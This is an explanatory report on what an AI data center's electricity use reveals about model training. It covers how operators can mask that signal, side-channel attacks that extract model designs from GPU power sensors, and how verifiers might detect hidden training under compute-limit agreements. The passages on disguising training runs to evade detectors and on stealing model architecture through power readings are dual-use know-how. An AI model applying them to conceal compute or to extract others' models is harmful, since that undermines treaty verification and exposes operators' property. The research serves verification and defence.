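# Hiding or Showing Data-Center Power Use: Protecting AI Labs from Espionage and Verifying Compute Limits

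## What a data center's power use shows, and who wants to read it

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use these sites mainly for training and inference. In training, they create a model by running huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. In inference, or serving, they run a finished model to answer users' requests. A chip's power draw changes with its work, so a record of a site's electricity use over time, called a power trace, contains information about that work. The pattern in the trace is the site's power signature.

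Two parties have reason to monitor a data center's power use. A collector is a foreign intelligence service that observes the site without permission. It wants to learn how much computing power a rival has, when the rival uses it, and what for. A verifier is the party with the right to check compliance under an international agreement. It wants to confirm that the operator (the company or state body that runs the site) has trained nothing the agreement forbids.

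Operators can mask the signature, meaning they change or hide it so that outsiders learn less from it. An operator may do this to keep its secrets from a collector. Masking to hide a breach of an agreement is concealment, and an outsider may be unable to tell the operator's purpose.

### Why training leaves a mark

A large training job runs on tens of thousands of GPUs working in lockstep. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA describe the cycle in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), using data from production clusters. In each iteration, every GPU first processes its own slice of a small batch of data. It runs the data through the model to get predictions, then works backwards to compute gradients, the numbers that indicate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Because the GPUs have different data, their gradients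 differ. The cluster therefore pauses to add them up and send the total back to each GPU, so that every copy of the model makes the same update. No GPU can begin the next iteration until this exchange is over.

During the computing phase, a GPU draws close to its rated maximum. During the exchange, its arithmetic units do little work, and its power can fall nearly to the idle level. One chip's dips would not be noticeable in a large building's total power use, but in a synchronous job the dips coincide and add up. Choukse and colleagues report that the swing can reach tens of megawatts within one data center in extreme cases, and that swings occur from about a second to tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. This regular rise and fall is the iteration cadence.

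Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, describe the cycle with a simple mathematical model that later work on detecting training has borrowed. In the model, an iteration lasts T = 1 / (f₀(1 + ξ)) seconds, where f₀ is the run's base frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second, and ξ is a random jitter with a standard deviation of 10%. The chips draw about their peak power P for 55% to 80% of each iteration and about 0.7P for the rest.

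Ko and Zhu based the frequency band and the 30% drop on earlier reports and profiling studies because operators of the newest sites had published no measurements. Other accounts describe a much deeper drop. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to damp the swings, describes a large cluster losing 80% to 95% of its load in a fraction of a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the engineering literature, describes facility power falling from near full to an idle floor of 20% to 25%. The modelled 30% is therefore probably cautious, at least for a cluster without smoothing equipment. Sources also disagree about the direction of the change. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike in power during the exchange phase, where the production data show a dip, though an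 observer looking for repetition could use either.

The cadence does reach the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint that grades the evidence on how data centers behave as electrical loads, cites a year of measurements by Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia's dense cluster of data centers. The measurements contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every two and a half seconds. Engineers at first took it for a stability problem on the grid and later traced it to the computing workload. This is a little slower than the band Ko and Zhu assumed, so "about once a second" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

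Over days and weeks, power use from serving follows users' habits, with the daily and weekly peaks that Mughees and colleagues describe, whereas a training run holds its level through the night. Over seconds, serving power fluctuates without a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that serving software adds and removes requests from the batch at every step, so the amount of work per step keeps changing. Newly arrived prompts also cause bursts of power at random moments. These fluctuations can be large, and in the simulations they have more power than those from training in the relevant frequency range. But they spread over a broad band, while those from training are concentrated in a narrow line. The traces are synthetic, and Kimpson and colleagues chose the amplitudes for serving themselves.

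### Four kinds of information in a trace

Total power draw is the easiest signal to read. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran identical training benchmarks on up to 16 servers, each with four of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, at a US national laboratory. Average power rose linearly with the number of servers. An observer who knows what kind of chip a site uses can therefore estimate roughly how many chips are busy from its power draw, after subtracting cooling and electrical losses. Those losses are about 9% to 17% of the energy at an efficient site, according to figures used by Mughees and colleagues. Total power is a poor guide to the kind of work, though, because training and serving need comparable amounts.

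Watching a data center's power level over weeks can show when a training run starts and stops. According to Mughees and colleagues, a run lasts from several days to several months, with thousands of chips at or near rated power throughout. If power use steps up, stays high through nights and weekends, and then steps down, that is a fair sign of such a run. Vercellino and colleagues also recorded a ramp of about three minutes at the start of each fine-tuning job (fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a particular task), while the servers loaded the model and the data. The end of a long run may suggest to a rival that a new model will soon be tested.

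A data center's power draw can change suddenly for reasons other than computing. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centers to move about 1,500 MW of load to backup power, and they stayed off the grid for hours. Cheerla points out that a cut in workload and a switch to backup power can produce identical readings at the grid connection, so an observer who took that drop as the end of a training run would have been wrong.

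The iteration cadence, unlike the power level, indicates that the chips are training in lockstep. In simulated traces, Kimpson and colleagues could detect at least 96% of the runs whose operators did not try to hide them. The exact frequency depends on model size, batch size, how the job is divided among the chips, and the network and hardware. A collector might get hints about a rival's methods from it, particularly by comparing successive runs, but the hints would be weak because so many factors affect a single number. A meter registers only a periodic pattern, so another load with a similar rhythm would look the same.

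A single chip's current reveals finer detail than any measurement of the whole building. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled it about 200,000 times a second for a total of 23.4 hours. The recordings covered the chip while it was idle, reading prompts, generating text and training a small model. On this one GPU, the patterns differed enough that a statistical model fitted only to idle and serving data flagged almost every stretch of training as not matching.

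Very little of that detail leaves the server. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but Cheerla notes that its power supply holds the input current steady for one or two mains cycles, which limits the time resolution at the facility level to roughly 50 milliseconds. The cadence is around a second, which is slow enough to pass through. Batteries and other storage further up the line can weaken its signal, and some operators install them to protect the grid.

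### Where an observer can stand

How much of this an observer can read depends on the distance from the chip:

| Position | Total level | Start and stop dates | Iteration cadence | Detail of a single chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or thermal camera | Rough estimate from heat and cooling plant | Coarse | No | No |
| Grid connection | Whole site | Yes | Yes, with several readings a second | No |
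| Building feed | One building | Yes | Yes, with several readings a second | No |
| Rack | One cabinet of servers | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Board | One chip | Yes, for that chip | Yes | Yes |

Satellites can observe a data center without anyone's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts them among national technical means, the sensors a state uses to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. Commercial satellite images now show objects smaller than a metre, including specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras detect the heat that a large computing site cannot easily avoid giving off. But that heat first passes through water loops and cooling towers, which smooth out any change as quick as a training iteration.

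At the grid connection, where the site's transformers join the utility's lines, how often readings are taken matters as much as where. Utilities usually compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Such records show how much power a site drew and on which dates, but not the cadence, because detecting a cycle takes more than two readings per repetition. The instruments behind Dominion's discovery, which grid engineers call synchrophasors or PMUs, commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. A collector who breaks into a utility's files gets whatever resolution the utility has kept.

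A grid operator can also compare power use across sites, which nobody at a single site can do. Some training jobs span several campuses, each with its own substation, and power use at all of them rises and falls with the same training iterations. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes* addresses this situation using the substation telemetry that utilities already collect for everyday control. Matching rhythms at distant sites suggest one large job, which would look like several smaller ones if each site were read separately. That difference could determine whether a training run is found to exceed a size limit.

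The building feed is the main cable or switchboard that supplies one building with power. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier's meter would realistically go here or at the rack, because inspectors could install it at an existing site and protect it against tampering. They think it would take perhaps ten readings a second. Metering closer to the chips is harder. A rack of NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin systems draws 190 to 230 kW, so metering 100 MW of them rack by rack would take around 500 meters. A probe on the board requires physical access to the server, which an operator worried about espionage has good reason to refuse.

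Spying and inspection can overlap. Wasil and colleagues include grid data "obtained via espionage" among the ways of checking an AI agreement, alongside devices that openly measure grid activity. A state could steal a utility's records to check a rival's compliance and use the same records to estimate the rival's progress. A reader is a verifier if an agreement entitles it to the data, but once the data are out, an operator cannot allow their use for verification while preventing their use for espionage. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, calls this problem a "transparency-security tradeoff", because even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

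### Compute limits

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model, or on who may train above that number. The best-known threshold of this type was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report to the federal government any training run of more than 10^26 operations. An international limit would have to go further, because the order did not forbid larger runs, but the threshold shows the scale inspectors would be dealing with. When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, the most powerful systems had taken about 10^25 operations to train.

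An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. The 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model would thus need 72 days at peak speed to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and about half a year at a more realistic 40% of peak. Ten times as many chips would reach it in a tenth of the time, so a verifier working from a power trace would have to multiply the size of the site by the length of the run and allow for how efficiently the chips were working. It would also have to know how much of the activity was training, since serving a popular model for a year can use a great many operations without being subject to the limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the auditor's task as confirming how much computation actually ran, which is harder than establishing whether any training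 took place.

As of late November 2026, no international compute limit appears to be in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes one, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when the parties to such an agreement should relax it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the latest understanding between the American and Chinese presidents concerns human control over military decisions and does not cover compute.

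## How power signatures are masked, and at what cost

Operators mask their power signatures to keep information from outsiders. Load smoothing flattens fast swings in power draw to protect equipment or the grid. It can also mask the signature, because the swings that cause problems for a utility are often the ones that reveal a training run. Before a compute limit is in force, an operator that flattens its load may be smoothing or masking, but it can't be hiding a violation of the limit.

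The same battery could serve all three purposes, though the standards differ. A utility needs the remaining swing to be too small to damage its generators and transformers. An intelligence collector can record for weeks and average over hundreds of thousands of iterations, so a swing that is harmless to the grid may still be readable. If a battery removes nine-tenths of a 30 MW swing, a 3 MW swing still follows the training run.

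### What power and emissions give away about a model

Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel. Information escapes through a physical effect of the computation, such as power use, heat or radio emissions, rather than through the computer's intended outputs.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used this method to recover part of the design of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, without physical access to the machine. Cloud providers can split one GPU among several customers, giving each its own share of the processor and memory. But the chip's power and temperature sensors measure the whole GPU, and any customer can query them without administrator rights. An attacker who rents one share can therefore track how much power another customer's model draws.

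The team ran models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU, and logged power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes at a time. They made 100 such recordings of each model, trained a small neural network on 80% of them, and tested it on the rest. For nine models the team had built, the network always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units each layer uses to relate words to one another. In the hardest group, it got the number of layers right 96% of the time. For eight public language models, it identified the right family 89% of the time on average, and running a second program on the same GPU barely changed that figure.

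An attacker can use such details to build a substitute model. The team trained a substitute for a public translation model with the same number of layers and heads, and its output closely matched the original's. They also built substitutes for two image-recognition models and used them to make images that the originals misclassified in about 93% of attempts.

The attack works only on model designs the attacker already knows, because its classifier chooses from a list of models it has seen. It was tested on small models, with up to about three billion parameters, while they were answering requests, not training. Its main limit is that it depends on a sensor inside the GPU. At a building's main feed, the same signal would be smoothed by the servers' power supplies and mixed with thousands of others. The defenses therefore also belong inside the server. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose letting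 only administrators read the sensors, or having the operator switch at random between variants of a model. NVIDIA told them that customers with sensitive work should turn the readings off.

Electromagnetic attacks try to recover a model's parameters, or weights. The attacker records the electromagnetic field that a GPU's die emits while it runs the model on inputs the attacker knows, then tries to calculate the weights from the recording. These signals fade quickly with distance, so this threat, too, arises close to the chip.

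### What the security guidance asks for

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its guide to protecting trained models from theft, the American policy research organisation RAND lists electricity use among the emissions an attacker might exploit. It adds that many people consider stealing a full set of weights through a side channel infeasible, because the weights are so large and the channel so slow. A rough calculation supports this view. A meter that takes ten readings a second, each accurate to one part in a thousand, delivers at most about 100 bits a second. Some frontier models took up a terabyte or more in 2024. Even if every bit carried information about the weights, copying one terabyte would take some 2,500 years.

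An encryption key is far smaller than the weights. At the same rate, 256 bits would leak in less than three seconds if using the key changed the power draw measurably. Detecting such a change is plausible on a circuit board but very unlikely at a substation. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing about $3,000, and it considers key theft the more realistic way for a side channel to endanger the weights.

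RAND's guide defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 4 covers only the simplest emission attacks. Machines that hold model weights should not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or sit beside a thin wall next to an untrusted space. Level 5 adds noise and time delays to the protected environment's external connections, along with the protection the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Neither level includes a measure to stop someone from reading the site's total power draw.

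Later guidance from the same organisation goes further on emissions. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) discuss protecting the techniques that make models better or cheaper. An insight may be short enough to share in a brief conversation, so channels that leak data slowly matter more for insights than for weights. Level 4 of their scheme includes shielding against radio emissions, noise to drown out side channels, and monitoring for suspicious radio signals. They advise organisations that expect to need this protection to start early, because modifying buildings takes a long time. They also warn that the two highest levels would probably reshape how a lab works and might require government help. The experts they consulted worried most about people, such as employees who talk too freely or are recruited by a rival.

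*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the newest official American document on data-center security, but it leaves power and cooling systems to a separate effort. It mentions side channels and malicious use of power or heat only as risks inside shared computing systems, and does not discuss what a site's electricity use reveals to outsiders. It does describe a relevant weakness in the baseboard management controller, a small processor in each server that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. The controller records power draw and temperature, and researchers have found flaws that give outsiders full remote access. A spy who broke into these controllers could read the power use of every server, even if a battery at the building's feed masked the site's total draw.

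None of this gives an operator much reason to mask a whole site's power signature to protect a model. The better reason is to protect the lab's strategy, since a rival can use the level and dates of the site's power use to estimate how far along the lab is.

### Flattening the cadence with stored energy

Masking methods differ in what they hide. In the table, the first three columns of answers apply to an observer at the grid connection, and the last applies to a probe close to the chip.

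| Means | Hides total level? | Hides start and stop dates? | Hides iteration cadence? | Hides detail of a single chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries and capacitors | No | Blurs them slightly | Yes | Only if mounted beside the chip |
| Filler computation | Yes, but shows the site's ceiling | Yes, if it also runs between jobs | Yes | Partly |
| Power caps | Lowers the peak | No | Partly or wholly | Partly |
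| Mixed workloads | Hides training's share | Yes, if other work takes over | Weakens it | No |
| Filters and shielding | No | No | No | Yes |
| On-site generation | Yes | Yes | Only with storage | No |

Batteries and capacitors store energy while the chips draw little power and release it while they draw a lot. A capacitor holds less energy than a battery of similar size but can absorb and release it faster. Suppose a load alternates between 100 MW for 0.65 seconds and 70 MW for 0.35 seconds, which is consistent with Ko and Zhu's model of a training run. Its mean is 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW. To keep the grid draw at that mean, the batteries or capacitors must supply 10.5 MW for 0.65 seconds and then absorb 19.5 MW for 0.35 seconds. Each step transfers about 6.8 MJ (1.9 kWh), ignoring losses.

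In general, the energy per cycle is

E = ΔP × d × (1 − d) × T,

where ΔP is the size of the swing, d the share of the cycle at high power, and T the length of the cycle. A deeper drop or a slower rhythm needs a larger store. If the load fell to 20 MW, near the idle floor, the store would have to move 18.2 MJ per cycle and absorb up to 52 MW. If it fell only to 70 MW but the cycle lasted 2.5 seconds, like the one Dominion measured, the figure would be about 17 MJ.

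These are small amounts of energy. An electric car's battery holds roughly thirty times the 1.9 kWh in the first example. The hard part is moving that energy at nearly 20 MW, once a second, about 7.8 million times in a 90-day run. Batteries wear out with use, so an operator would need either capacitors or a battery so large that each cycle used only a small fraction of its capacity. Energy losses are a smaller problem. About 14.7 GWh would pass through the storage system over the 90 days, and losing a tenth of that would add up to about 1.5 GWh, less than 1% of the 193 GWh that the run consumes.

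Data centers already have much of the necessary hardware for other reasons. Large sites have uninterruptible power supplies, battery systems that carry the load when the grid fails. Mughees and colleagues put the conversion losses of the usual type at 2% to 4%, and these losses occur whether or not the operator also uses the batteries for smoothing. They note that storage works best when it is ready before the load changes. This makes training easier to smooth than serving, because software schedules the power swings of a training run and the operator can anticipate them.

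A store just big enough to hide the cadence costs less, but it will not hide longer pauses. Training jobs stop now and then to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and Mughees and colleagues list these stops among the events that can idle a large part of the chips. If the example load fell to 20 MW for 30 seconds, the store would have to absorb about 580 kWh to keep the draw at 89.5 MW, roughly 300 times as much as in one iteration.

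The start of a run is also hard to hide. An operator could program the store so that the grid draw follows the load slowly, with a time constant of ten seconds. The main component of the once-a-second 30 MW swing would then shrink by a factor of about 63, from an amplitude of 17 MW to 0.27 MW. But when the load climbed from 20 MW to 89.5 MW at the start of the run, the store would have to supply the difference until the grid draw caught up. That takes 69.5 MW × 10 seconds, or about 190 kWh, which is a hundred times the energy of one cycle of the swing, and the observer would still see the load rise within a minute.

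### The grid's own reasons for smoothing

Operators also have reasons to smooth their power draw that are unrelated to espionage. Choukse and colleagues looked for ways to protect the grid from the power swings of their training clusters, using the training software, the GPUs and the building's power equipment. *EasyRider* addresses the same problem with added hardware. Although neither is a proposal for secrecy, adopting either one would also weaken the iteration cadence visible in an operator's power draw.

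Recent trouble on the grid has strengthened the case for steadier data-center loads. In 2022 and 2023, data-center load in Dominion's network oscillated at about 14.7 cycles a second, on and off for months. According to Mughees and colleagues, a Dominion investigation in 2025 traced an oscillation at that frequency in northern Virginia to a single campus. In July 2026, a line fault in the same region made data centers drop more than 3 GW of load within a short time, twice as much as in a similar event in 2024. Protective equipment, not training, causes this second kind of event, so a battery that smoothed the power swings from training would not by itself prevent it. Both kinds, however, lead utilities to ask for loads that change slowly and predictably, and grid rules are starting to reflect this.

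Mughees and colleagues write that data centers can support the grid by, among other things, limiting how fast their load rises or falls and using storage that responds to grid conditions. An operator that did both would have a flat power trace for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so an outsider can learn little from a flat trace about why it is flat. A meter between the storage and the chips would still record the cadence of the chips' power use, because the storage changes only the load upstream of it.

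### Filler computation, power caps and mixed workloads

An operator can also flatten the load by having each GPU do useless multiplications during the exchange phase. In the example, this work fills the 30 MW dip for 0.35 seconds of every second and raises the mean from 89.5 MW to 100 MW. Over 90 days, the filler uses 22.7 GWh, which adds 12% to the run's own energy use and costs about $1.1 million at an assumed price of $50 per MWh. With the deeper dip to 20 MW, the filler would use 60.5 GWh, almost 40% of what the run itself uses.

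Filler therefore wastes far more electricity than a store, but it needs no new hardware and could start with a software update. Unlike a store, it can also hide when runs start and stop, if the operator keeps the chips busy between them. Suppose the site would otherwise idle at 20 MW for a month between two runs. Holding it at 89.5 MW would take about another 50 GWh, or $2.5 million at the same price. The trace would then show how much power the site can draw, but not how much of that the operator uses for real work. Filler also wears the chips, adds heat that the cooling plant has to remove, and may slow the exchange if it competes for the same memory or for the GPU's power budget.

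Power caps limit the maximum draw of each GPU, which lowers the peaks instead of filling the dips. If the example load could never exceed 70 MW, its cadence would disappear, but the run would take longer. If a chip's speed in the computing phase falls in proportion to its power, that phase would last 0.93 seconds instead of 0.65, each iteration would take 28% longer, and the 90-day run would need 115 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because chips tend to do more work per unit of energy at lower power. Under the same assumption, a milder cap of 85 MW would halve the swing and lengthen the run by about 11%.

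A power cap costs nothing to install, and the operator can combine it with a smaller battery. But it doesn't hide the run's start and end dates, and it makes the run longer. On the assumption above, total energy stays at 193 GWh because the lower draw lasts proportionally longer. For a lab racing its competitors, the four extra weeks may matter more than any electricity bill.

The cheapest way to fill a dip in power use is with useful work. If an operator runs training and serving side by side, an outsider sees only their combined power use, which hides training's share. When a long run ends, the operator can give the freed chips to smaller experiments or to bulk processing that has no deadline, and total power use hardly changes. Serving is harder to use as filler. Mughees and colleagues point out that operators generally cannot postpone individual requests without making users wait too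 long, so they cannot adjust serving on command to cover the gaps in a training run.

Mixing workloads does less to hide the cadence of a training run. Several unrelated jobs would blur one another's power swings because their dips rarely coincide. If four independent jobs each swing by 7.5 MW, their typical combined swing is about 15 MW, half of the 30 MW they would produce in step. One large job gets no such smoothing because its chips work in lockstep. Serving users adds noise, but the noise is spread over such a broad range of frequencies that hiding a training run's narrow spectral line would take a great deal of serving, which would occupy chips that could be training the next model.

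### Filters and shielding

The remaining fine detail, which reveals what a single chip is doing, leaks through fast variations in current and through radio emissions. Filters on the power cables remove the fast variations, and a Faraday enclosure, a conductive shell around a room or rack, blocks the radio emissions. Neither hides the three slower kinds of information, because electricity still has to enter the building through a cable, and neither measure changes the slower variations in that current.

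The servers' own power supplies already do much of this filtering. The remaining threat is an attacker who can place a probe or an antenna inside. Shielding against such an attacker is expensive mainly because of the building work, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as something to plan years ahead. A shielded enclosure also needs openings for cooling and network cables, and each opening is a possible leak. A hall that draws 100 MW turns nearly all of it into heat, so its cooling openings cannot be small.

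### Hiding the level of a long run

Energy storage cannot hide how much electricity a large run uses. The example run draws 89.5 MW for 90 days, or about 193 GWh. A 1 GWh battery, which holds more than 500,000 times the energy of one iteration, could supply the run for about 11 hours. It could instead disguise the start of the run by spreading the rise from 20 MW to 89.5 MW over about 29 hours, but an observer with daily readings would still date the run to within a day or two.

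The two remaining methods are filler, which hides the level of power use by keeping it permanently high, and on-site generation, which hides it by keeping the draw from the grid low. To make the example site look idle at the grid connection, generators on the campus would have to supply an average of 69.5 MW throughout the run, or about 150 GWh in total. The operator would have to pay for the generators, fuel and staff. Some operators will already have part of the plant, because data centers keep generators for emergencies, but the cost of running generators for a few hours a year is a poor guide to the cost of running them for three months.

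Generators alone would make the cadence easier to spot. Turbines are slow to change their output, and Mughees and colleagues warn that AI workloads can ramp faster than upstream generation can respond. If the turbines held steady at 69.5 MW, the grid would have to cover the rest, which would alternate between 30.5 MW and 0.5 MW every second. An observer at the connection would see a low average draw with a large, regular swing. The operator would also need the 6.8 MJ store, or would have to disconnect from the grid and let the store and the turbines handle every fluctuation.

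On-site generation hides the run from the utility but creates other evidence. Gas turbines need fuel, and a collector can steal the pipeline company's records as easily as a utility's. The turbines also add heat, which makes the run easier to find with an infrared camera on a satellite. At an assumed efficiency of 40%, they would burn 224 MW of fuel to produce 89.5 MW of electricity, and nearly all of the 224 MW would leave the site as heat, two and a half times as much as if the power came from the grid.

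## How well a power meter can detect training

A verifier uses software to decide whether a power trace shows training. The detection rate is the share of training that a test catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases, in which only permitted work is running, that it wrongly flags. Judging a test requires both rates, because a test that flagged everything would catch every training run but also flag every honest case.

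Four studies from 2026 tested such software at different distances from the chip, on ordinary workloads and on training that the researchers had disguised.

### Counters inside the chip

Every recent NVIDIA GPU monitors its own state, and software on the same machine can read the results with almost no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, taken once a second: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Power is just one of the nine, so a verifier with only a power meter would have less information.

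They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's data-center B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their software reduced each half-minute of a recording to 166 numbers describing its averages, trends and repetitions. It passed these to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that are each built from a different sample of labelled examples and whose predictions are combined by vote. On runs that were not used to build it, the forest was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

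A 3% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 30-second intervals, so a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The errors probably cluster in a few kinds of work. A verifier could require several flags in a row or set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training.

Some permitted work looks much like training at any given moment. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of work other than training on one H100, and in 101 of them the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Their forest therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

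They then ran five rounds of inventing disguises for training and retraining the forest to detect them. After training on examples of a disguise, the forest caught that disguise every time. On disguises absent from its training data, it averaged 95.2%. Training spread over up to eight GPUs was easier to catch than training on one. Detection fell furthest when the evader had a copy of an earlier version of the forest and could design disguises to evade it. The forest caught 87% of the training in one family of such disguises and 43% in the other. A verifier would therefore have to protect its own software from theft.

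The operator also controls the computer that reports the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the chips gain three protections: a path for the readings that the operator cannot alter, a cryptographic signature on each reading, and a check at startup that the monitoring software is genuine.

An outside meter can check a GPU's power readings and help detect some disguised workloads. An experiment on one desktop computer compared the GPU's reported power with a meter at the wall socket, using 13,571 pairs of readings. With honest workloads, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each watt that the GPU reported, so the internal sensor was accurate. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, raising the power drawn outside the GPU from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. The wall meter recorded this increase, which the GPU's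 counters could not measure.

### A probe on one chip's cable

A verifier with its own sensor does not need to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that supply one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 genuine five-second recordings, covering training and inference of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 other kinds of activity.

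A random forest classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was the last phase of each step, when the chip writes the new parameter values, which does not happen during inference. Memory speed limits this phase, so the chip's arithmetic units are less active and the current fluctuates differently.

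The very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp still got 94.6% accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second. Even that rate is thousands of times faster than a realistic meter on a building's feed would record.

The researchers made 680 more recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, and tested each kind on a random forest trained only on the others. The forest caught three kinds at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule aimed at the parameter-writing phase raised that to at least 98%. They chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings, so its false-alarm rate on other recordings is less certain.

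Disguising its power use slowed training by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips.

All of these measurements come from a single GPU, and the inference recordings contain only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. The results may not carry over to other recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson rebuilt the classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied it to his own recordings of an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training flagged every stretch of honest prompt reading as training. The version that had learned only from genuine work flagged 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. Kimpson's equipment sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain part of the failure, but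 his rebuilt classifier was also less accurate than the original on the original data. A verifier who bought a classifier tested elsewhere would face the same uncertainty about whether it would work on their own recordings.

### Checking what the operator declared

Kimpson's own method, published in November, does not need to recognise training. The operator declares what the chip will run, and inspectors record the chip doing each declared job. A statistical model learns from these recordings and scores how unusual each later five-second window is. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold, which is set so that 95% of windows in separate recordings of declared work score below it.

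The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including disguised training, although it had not learned from examples of either. Kimpson also hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes in a day of declared serving. The monitor detected all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. Of these, 47 began while an earlier alarm was still on.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It spent only about 28 minutes generating text. No alarm sounded during those minutes, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate of six alarms an hour.

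An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards inspections, where an anomaly prompts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation.

The method also depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, a fault that inspectors would quickly notice. When the reference included training, the monitor missed some hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to watch the recordings being made and to test the monitor with known training work. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a short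 reference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of serving on other days.

His experiment used one chip and one small model of 168 million parameters, and he did not adapt the disguises to this detector. A commercial site may serve dozens of models, and inspectors would need recordings of every kind of declared work.

### Following the cadence from outside the building

A meter on a building's feed gives the verifier a single series of power readings for thousands of chips. The clearest sign of training left in those readings is the regular timing of the training iterations. In October, Kimpson and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of whether a verifier can detect that pattern at the building's feed. They used simulated power traces.

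The training cadence drifts because every GPU waits for the slowest one, and an overheating chip or a congested network can change the length of an iteration for anywhere from seconds to hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency loses the signal when the peak moves. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes.

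The detector starts with a five-minute trace at 20 readings a second and subtracts the average. It cuts the trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, with a new frame starting every eight seconds. For each frame it computes a spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in power occurs at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, and the detector keeps the 23 frequency steps between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, where most training cadences should lie.

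Next, it measures how far each frequency stands out within its own frame:

L = ln(S / S_median),

where S is the power at that frequency and S_median is the median power across the 23 steps. A frequency with typical power has L = 0, and one with five times the typical power has L = 1.61. Because each frame has its own median, a gradual change in the site's total load does not look like a signal.

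The detector then searches for the best path through the frames. A path picks one frequency in each frame, gains the L of every frequency it picks, and loses one point for each step it moves up or down between frames. Its score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j, kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

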